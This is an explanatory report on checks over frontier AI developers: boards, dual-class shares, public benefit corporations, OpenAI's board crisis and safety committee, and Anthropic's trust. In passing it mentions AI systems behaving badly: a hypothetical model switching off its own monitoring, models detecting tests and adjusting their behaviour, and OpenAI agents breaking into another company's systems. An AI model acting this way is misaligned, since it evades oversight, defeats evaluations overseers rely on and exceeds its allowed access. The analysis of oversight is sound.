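# Checks and balances on frontier AI developers: boards, investors, public opinion and outside oversight

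## Who holds power over an AI company, and what a working check needs

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. Only a handful exist, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A small number of people inside each one decide what to train, how long to test it, when to release it and how much freedom to give AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Those decisions affect many people who have no vote in them. A check on a developer is a person or body that can find a serious problem, challenge a decision, and change or stop it in time. Directors, investors, employees, customers, outside testers, regulators and judges all arguably count as checks, but they differ a lot in what they can do.

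### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders own a company, elect its directors and vote on some major transactions, but they do not run it. Delaware's company law governs OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large American firms. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Boards rarely handle daily management. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, they oversee long-term plans and hire and fire the senior executives. The executives decide most of the rest. A chief executive can therefore order a training run without shareholder approval, but the board can fire the chief executive at a single meeting. Sam Altman briefly lost his job at OpenAI this way in 2023.

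Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on its behalf. The duty of loyalty prohibits self-dealing. It also requires directors to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law, and to monitor whether managers follow them. The duty of care requires directors to obtain the important facts and read them critically before deciding.

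Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the "business judgment rule", a judge will not second-guess a decision that unconflicted directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Only gross negligence breaches the duty, and even then a company's charter can exempt directors from paying damages. So if no law forbids releasing a dangerous model, a board that studies the test results and approves the release faces little risk from shareholder lawsuits. A safety statute changes this, because directors who break the law to make a profit breach their duty of loyalty.

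### Votes and money can come apart

In the simplest company, each share carries one vote, so whoever invests most of the money gets most of the votes. Many technology companies have dropped that rule. SpaceX, which has an AI division, listed on the stock market in June 2026 with one vote for each share the public could buy and ten for each share held by Elon Musk and a small group of insiders. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) estimates that Musk has a claim on about 42% of the company's cash flows but holds more than 80% of the votes. It also reports that about 10% of US companies going public in 2000 had shares with unequal voting rights, compared with about 35% in 2025.

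Reuters' *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) describes the usual dispute over companies with several share classes. Supporters want to shield founders with a long view from short-term market pressure, while critics think insiders with secure votes are no longer accountable to anyone. The evidence is mixed. Reuters cites one study in which such companies outperformed over five and ten years, and another in which their higher valuations turned into a discount roughly seven to nine years after listing. Adams and Ferreira call the literature on company value inconclusive, and found no sign that chief executives of these companies stay in office longer. These findings concern shareholder returns and executive tenure, so they give little guidance on whether a founder with secure control makes safer decisions for people outside the company.

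Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026 takes the separation further, with five classes of share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a single share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything but no claim on profits. Another single share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, elect a majority of the directors. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, while partners such as Amazon and Google hold shares with the same economic rights but almost no votes. Under this arrangement, investors cannot remove a board for being too cautious or too reckless.

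### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's operating business. Delaware introduced this form in 2013 for companies that want to make a profit and serve a stated public purpose. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may weigh the interests of staff, customers or the public only where doing so serves shareholders, according to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in its charter.

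The first court ruling on that duty came on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, needed cash and accepted a rescue from two existing investors that could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated it, mainly over how hard they had searched for a better deal. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must try to get the best value for shareholders, a rule known as Revlon after a 1986 case. The judge held that getting the best value cannot be the sole aim of a PBC's directors and dismissed the claims, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. This gives a PBC's board room to pursue its mission, since it can turn down the highest bidder if it has weighed the other interests.

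Forcing a board to use that room is much harder. Directors satisfy their duty in a balancing decision if they were informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve the decision. This protects a board that chooses caution, but equally one that hears the safety case and chooses speed. The Delaware Code also states explicitly that directors owe no duty to the people who stand to benefit from the mission. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so anyone else has to sue under another law. The shareholders who sue need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a listed company worth $1 trillion, $2 million is 0.0002% of the stock, so a modest fund could meet the requirement.

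### Five conditions for a working check

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal–agent problem. One party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. The agent knows things the principal cannot easily observe and has somewhat different goals. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes these relationships as nested in frontier AI: society relies on governments, governments on developers, and boards on executives. In each relationship, the party that acts may know more and may have stronger reasons to go ahead than to pause. Appointing a supervisor helps, but it adds another such relationship, because somebody then has to judge the supervisor.

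Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the ability to warn, audit or publish a report does not amount to control. Their account implies that control requires information, authority, independence, time, and consequences for failing to act. Suppose a tester finds that a model has been switching off its own monitoring. The finding has to reach someone who understands it. That person must be able to halt the release, whereas most people in a company can only recommend a delay, and must be able to do so without risking a salary or a promotion. All this has to happen while a halt would still change the outcome. The person must also face consequences for reading the report and doing nothing.

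The second condition, stop authority, is the rarest. It is the recognised power to halt a training run, a release or running AI agents, not just to advise a halt. As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues could see in October 2026, no developer had named anyone outside the company who held this power. They also treat stop authority as only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

On the fifth condition, they distinguish answerability from accountability, which people often confuse. Answerability means having to explain a decision. Accountability also requires that a bad explanation can lead to a correction, a change in the institution or a penalty. The PBC form shows the difference. Directors must give shareholders a statement at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit, but a weak statement has no automatic consequences, and directors need not publish it unless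 the charter or bylaws require that.

Harsher penalties for bad outcomes would push people toward whichever decision is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge the process, by whether the people deciding disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warnings in writing. Delaware's courts already look at process, but their test is so forgiving that almost any informed and unconflicted decision passes. A process standard would need to be much stricter to deter bad decisions.

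*Who Can Say No?* argues from older institutions and governance theory. Its authors have not tried the scheme on an AI company, and they say that theory does not show their measures will work. Three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review. The five conditions are still useful as a list of ways a check can fail.

### How growing capability strains each condition

When an overseer knows too little, the usual remedy is disclosure. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure becomes less effective as AI systems exceed their overseers' ability to understand them. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model protected by trade-secret law. If its owner were ordered to disclose it, any trained statistician could review it. With a frontier model, an evaluator may have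 every internal parameter and training log and still be unable to predict what the model will do in use. Recent models can detect with nearly 80% accuracy when they are being tested, and adjust their behaviour. Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because centrifuges stay in place and can be counted.

An AI company's overseer may receive all the facts and still not understand them, and this gap in understanding widens with each more capable model. The problem goes beyond the ordinary principal–agent problem, in which the principal could understand the facts if the agent shared them.

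Rost argues that authority holds up better because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works inside. To test the wider argument, Rost rated six oversight arrangements against six standards from political theory, on a scale from strong to failing. The US regulator of medical devices, which can order recalls, had one "strained" rating and no failures. Sentencing software and the EU's AI Act each had three strained ratings. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was rated strained or failing on four standards, and developers' voluntary commitments were rated strained or failing on all six. Rost used the sixth arrangement, international nuclear inspection, as an analogy and did not include it in this ranking.

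The ratings are limited evidence, because one person devised the framework and gave every score, and there are only six cases. The most capable systems are also overseen by the weakest institutions, so the sample cannot show whether capability or poor design causes the strain. Without the voluntary commitments, the counts are three, one, three and four, which does not show a clear trend. Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses and thinks two observations are most likely to hold up: that models game their tests, and that nobody can count capabilities the way inspectors count centrifuges. Neither observation depends on the scores, and both make the power to stop a system less reassuring, because whoever holds it still needs to know when to use it.

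Time runs short partly because much happens before the public sees a model. Developers use new models internally before releasing them. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release "the last of potentially hundreds of decisions", so a check that begins at release comes late. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing broke into another company's systems. Engineers had noticed some of the odd traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until July.

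Using AI to build AI leaves even less time for checking. If models write the code and run the experiments, the next generation arrives sooner, while human reviewers work at about the same speed as before. Reviewers can use AI too, but then they rely on the kind of system they are supposed to be checking. *Who Can Say No?* treats building faster than anyone can check as a choice, unlike the scientific difficulty of understanding the models, and proposes that developers publish how long building and checking each took.

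Some decisions also cannot be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot retrieve every copy. The authority to stop such a decision helps only before it is carried out, and a fine or lawsuit afterwards does little to repair the damage.

Oversight can lose its independence in less visible ways. The people able to read the evidence have often worked for a developer or soon will, and an outside supervisor depends on the developer for access. The sums at stake also make refusal expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

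### The main checks and their levers

A check on an AI company is binding only if the company must comply when someone uses it. Governments have the widest powers in principle, but when Rost surveyed the field in early 2026, they had used them sparingly on frontier models. California's SB 53 required frontier developers to report serious incidents but gave the state no power over releases. The UK's AI Security Institute could not demand access to models or block them. The EU's AI Act allows authorities to withdraw systems that break its rules, but most of the bodies it created were not yet operating.

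| Check | Who holds it | Strongest lever | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board | Directors | Dismissing the chief executive | Yes, as long as the directors keep their own seats |
| Mission trust | Trustees without a financial stake, as at Anthropic | Electing most of the directors | Yes, but over who sits on the board; a particular release is up to others |
| Shareholder vote | Founders and investors | Electing or replacing directors | Only for those with enough votes; public investors in SpaceX and Anthropic lack them |
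| Internal challenge | Risk officers, auditors and employees | Taking a warning to the board, or refusing to do the work | No |
| Public opinion | Customers, voters, recruits and local communities | Withholding money, votes or labour | No |
| Outside evaluation | Independent testers and government institutes | Publishing a warning | No |
| Regulation | Legislatures and agencies | Legal duties with penalties | Yes, within what the law covers, which so far is mostly reporting |
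| Courts | Judges, once someone with the right to sue does so | Ordering a company to act, stop or pay | Yes, though usually after the event |

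## A board that can dismiss the chief executive: OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it launched a commercial arm to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept full control of it. Investors could put in billions of dollars without gaining a vote on the board's members. The directors owed their duty to the mission, so in principle they could dismiss a chief executive who was making investors rich while endangering the public.

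### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair, and Brockman then quit. Their four votes out of six were enough, and they needed nobody else's approval. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but they gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

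Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Talks failed, and on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered Altman and Brockman a new AI lab to run. On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. Reuters reported the same day that investors were considering suing the board.

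On the night of Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. The review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but Altman's conduct had not made removal necessary. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 and kept the full report private. Altman rejoined the board at the same time.

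### Why the dismissal did not hold

The directors gave up their seats in a negotiation because the company they legally controlled depended on staff who could leave and on computers supplied by Microsoft. No court or shareholder overruled them. The nonprofit also had only a small financial stake. Press reports from 2023 put its share of the commercial arm at about 2%, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by lawyers and a former employee who campaigned against OpenAI's later plans. Almost all the money at risk belonged to people without a vote, including employees who were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

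If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same researchers would have built the same kind of models at a company with no charitable mission. By holding out, the directors could have defeated the purpose of their power.

People still disagree about the lesson. Some blame how the directors handled the dismissal. They told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement, had no lasting successor ready, and gave the staff one vague sentence to explain the removal of a popular leader. Toner gave details in a 2024 podcast interview, saying that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If the directors had published their evidence on the first day, they might have kept enough of the staff. Others think no explanation would have been enough, given the money at stake and Microsoft's open offer of jobs. Altman's supporters say that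 employees and investors stopped four people from wrecking a company without good cause, so the reversal was itself a check that worked.

The events can't settle the first disagreement, because the board never made its full case while the dismissal stood. The review partly supports Altman's side, but the directors who replaced the old board commissioned it. It also contradicts the popular account, in which a cautious board tried to stop a reckless chief executive. Still, trust and safety are hard to separate here, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety either. On any of these readings, removing Altman required more than a vote, and the directors had not prepared for what came after it.

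### What two attorneys general obtained in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and fund work in health care, education and science. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out that the nonprofit's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

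Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pushed back, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The restructuring went through in late October 2025. Its main terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, and Jennings obtained very similar commitments in a "statement of no objection". The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain compared the result with the earlier arrangements:

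| | Structure from 2019 | OpenAI's proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full management control | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors, can remove them, and can veto safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | On all decisions | No | On safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |
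| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control of the whole business | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 written conditions |
| Control of AGI once it exists | The nonprofit's | No special right | No special right |

The 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. By the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The money gives the Foundation more influence than the old nonprofit had, but also a reason to want growth. Its right to extra shares pays out only if OpenAI's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this rewards speed and could bias decisions about releasing models.

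**Appointing and removing directors.** The Foundation's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, as can a two-thirds vote of shareholders, which can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors had no such vote in 2023. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of all the other shares would have to be voted in favor, so a removal it opposes is unlikely for now. That percentage would fall if new share issues diluted the Foundation's stake.

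The decision to dismiss the chief executive now formally belongs to the company's board. If that board refused, the Foundation could replace its members and let the new ones decide. Nearly the same people sit on the company's and the Foundation's boards, so this extra step rarely matters.

The company's charter requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". This is much stricter than the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. The rule does not cover other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

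The wording of the mission matters more under such a rule. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, and critics treated this as removing safety from the mission. The legal effect is probably small, because the California Attorney General's memorandum defines the mission as the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which did not change. The certificate's 2020 text defines the purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and mentions safe development only as something that OpenAI "may" support.

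Members of one of the Foundation board's committees must be available to meet California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company executives every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a weakening of its special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta's office can hire experts to examine such a change at the Foundation's expense. These rights protect the structure well but cover conduct less fully. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations", but no clause specifically requires it to tell Bonta's office that a model passed review over someone's objections.

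The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreements, and neither OpenAI nor California's attorney general can end the California agreement alone. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded in November 2025, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer argued that shareholders who sue would also have a better case than at an ordinary public benefit corporation, because they could point to a specific duty in the charter. Whitmer co-wrote Not For Private Gain's analyses, so the podcast and those documents largely give one group's view.

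### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation uses its safety powers through its board's Safety and Security Committee. The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all of the board's meetings and receives its papers. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the restructuring.

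This written authority to order a stop is narrower than the power to dismiss a chief executive, which may make it easier to use. Staff facing a delay have to wait, whereas in 2023 the board asked them to accept a leader they had not chosen.

The agreement is less clear about the committee's powers before a release. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", but the memorandum's only example of what it can order is halting a release. The text neither rules out nor expressly grants the power to stop a training run or an internal test. The July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents happened at this pre-release stage.

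#### Evidence that the committee has used its power

Kolter testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought over the company's turn away from its nonprofit origins. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that on many other occasions its questions, or its requests for more data before a final review, had held a model up. He also said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the trial transcript in a September review of OpenAI's compliance with the agreements.

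This sworn testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what reaches it. The two formal delays also meet the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, who discount untested stop authority, but they are a mild test. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and one or both delays may predate the restructuring, since the committee already existed in 2024. Kolter also described requests that the company accepted. Outsiders know of no case where the committee halted a release that the chief executive was determined to make, which would be the closest parallel to 2023.

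### Doubts about the committee

#### Overlapping boards

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The others had to look after the mission as Foundation directors and, except on safety matters, weigh shareholders' returns as company directors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

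Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power over appointments would do nothing for the mission and would mostly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The agreed remedy is annual training on the two sets of duties, given by the company's own chief compliance officer together with outside lawyers. Overlap between the boards lets the Foundation's directors see whatever the company's directors see, but it also makes the problem of independence worse.

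Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, also points to Taylor, who chairs both boards and runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. D'Angelo, who was one of the safety committee's four members in November 2025, owns shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Several of the people with the power to slow OpenAI down would therefore gain from its growth, though none of this is evidence that a director let money decide a safety question.

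#### Part-time members without known staff

80,000 Hours reported that the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff in November 2025. Whitmer thought it was a good group but feared it would lack the fortitude to block a product worth billions. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain still found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to run its grants, but it had no chief executive.

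Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* suggests that the Foundation's leaders may not see this as a gap. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor said it did not, called it a "grantmaking organization", and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A charity can oversee a research lab without having its own, but if the company ensures safety and four part-time directors review its work, the directors depend heavily on what the company chooses to show them.

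The Foundation could change this without anyone's permission. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company must supply the people, research access and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But the Foundation can leave this right unused, and the memorandum has no specific rule on staffing the committee, so *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far in saying that the memorandum requires proper staffing. The committee would also need some staff of its own, because people on loan from the company would be checking the work of an employer they might return to.

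#### What counts as "safety and security"

The mission-only duty and the committee's approval right both depend on the phrase "safety and security", but OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets it. The contract between the company and the Foundation is private, as is the September 2024 board resolution that first set out the committee's authority.

A vague phrase could favour either the committee or the company, depending on who defines it. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours episode, noted that if the committee defines it, the committee could put almost any condition on releases. If the company defines it, the committee may see only what the company has already labelled a safety question. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

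It is also unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval or the committee can only block it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for judging dangerous capabilities, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can step in. An "approval right" could mean either. The difference matters because the members are part-time, and an overloaded committee would delay a release that needed its approval but let through one that it could only block. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that models do reach the committee before release, but it does not show which reading is right.

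The same uncertainty applies to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but outsiders do not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain agents, which it would have needed to know about to act. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the incident in November 2026, names both the Foundation and the company as defendants.

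### Changes since September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021, then founded a nonprofit in the same field and worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He attends the company's board as an observer without a vote.

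The agreements required the Foundation to have a second director with no seat on the company's board within a year, and the appointment met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls it the bare minimum and possibly a public-relations move after the Hugging Face incident, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. That criticism is fair about the full board, but it understates the change to a committee of part-time members that had only one other specialist in AI research in November 2025.

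Christiano has also been unusually blunt for a new director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said that a catastrophic loss of control over AI was possible "in the very near term" and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Christiano also asked outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. However, one expert cannot fix the shortage of staff, and the appointment limits Christiano's work at the government's testing centre, where Christiano remains a senior adviser but has stepped back from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

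The company must also report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress toward the mission. No report had appeared when Not For Private Gain completed its review in September, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. The group wanted the report to cover when the committee had used its powers, what staff and money it had, and how it learned of incidents. The memorandum requires none of this, so OpenAI could comply with a report mostly about its charitable grants.

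In June 2026 OpenAI submitted confidential papers for a stock-market listing to the US securities regulator but left the timing open (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Three weeks later Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman might wait for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety and alignment (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Both safety and the hope of a higher valuation may have motivated the delay, so it is weak evidence that safety concerns alone can hold back a profitable step.

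A stock market listing would bring in many new shareholders with no commitment to the mission, and issuing new shares could dilute the Foundation's 26% stake. A listing is not in itself one of the four changes that require notice to California. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's special shares and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. The company cannot weaken those shares without the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation's board would make that decision, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company.

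## A trust that elects most directors: Anthropic, compared with founder-controlled companies

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its oversight avoids OpenAI's problem of overlapping boards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026, and none of the trustees was also a director.

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. It thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because that legal form makes directors accountable only to shareholders. Directors chosen by people who own no shares might find it easier to put safety ahead of revenue.

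### Who votes on what

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The public could buy only one of the five classes of share described in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), a version of the prospectus filed two days before trading began.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
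| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, within 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors | No |
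| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders use their Class F share to choose the other three. The founders' 50.1% of the vote does not count in the election of the trust's four.

The founders own far less of the company than they control. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion for all seven. The company also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that the founders own around 10% of Anthropic. Their Class A shares carry votes as well, so their share of the general vote is somewhat above 50.1%. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under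 proxies that the charities cannot revoke.

New share issues cannot dilute the Class F share. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could give away 98% without losing a say in how the group votes. Public shareholders decide a question only if most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, in which case the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders.

Founder control ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, which could be decades away. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. An investor who wanted to take over the shareholder-elected seats would have to win more than one annual election. The trust's right to elect a majority of the board has no end date.

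### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the sitting trustees have chosen their successors since then. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who designed the arrangement, compares this to how the directors of a nonprofit hospital choose their successors. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments and consider their views, but the trustees make the choice.

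Each trustee serves a one-year term. The designers present this as accountability, since colleagues regularly re-evaluate each trustee. It also lets a majority of trustees drop a stubborn colleague within a year without giving a reason.

Trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. Now that the company is listed, a trustee could presumably own a little through an index fund, but the amount would be tiny compared with what founders and early employees have at stake. At OpenAI, by contrast, several of the people overseeing safety have business ties to the company.

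The trustees in late October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat was empty. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the stock-market listing to put growing pressure on the arrangement.

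#### A majority on paper

In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that his appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority.

The trust's appointees held a majority of the board for about a month. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May, and the trust had not filled the seat by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a close reading of the company's charter posted on the forum LessWrong. That left three trust appointees (Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell) and three other directors: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had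 a conflict of interest.

For more than four months, the trust's appointees could not outvote the rest of the board. No founder or investor caused this, and the trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the vacant seat.

### Overruling or changing the trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors, so this option is no longer available. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The designers called this option a "failsafe" against the trustees, and the required supermajority grows over time.

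The founders' special share did not exist in 2023, and it matters a lot for the last route. Suppose removing the trust took 75% of all votes and the founders' 50.1% counted toward that threshold. The founders would also need about half of the Class A votes, or about 70% of them if the threshold were 85%. Outside investors could not reach either threshold without the founders, so the founders could block any attempt by others to remove the trust.

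According to loops, the September 2026 charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, and converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any override would therefore have to come from the trust agreement.

The board's nominating committee has a more modest way to challenge the trustees, which is to send an individual appointment or removal by the trust to a vote of employees. Employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a competitor, so the voters would be people still committed to the company. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors choose nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company", and the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

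Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That seems right for a dispute over a particular director, but the seat would still belong to the trust, which could presumably propose someone else. Employees are also hard to predict, since many own stock and would gain from a profitable release, while some joined because of the company's stance on safety. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed its chief executive.

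### Example: a release that the trustees think is unsafe

Suppose Dario Amodei wants to release a profitable model in two weeks, and the trustees believe it is unsafe.

Amodei may not need a board vote to release a model. Neither loops's description of the charter nor the designers' account of the trust includes a rule that directors must approve a release. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, left such decisions to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, who had to share them with the board and the trust before going ahead. This requirement gave directors and trustees advance notice but did not pause the release.

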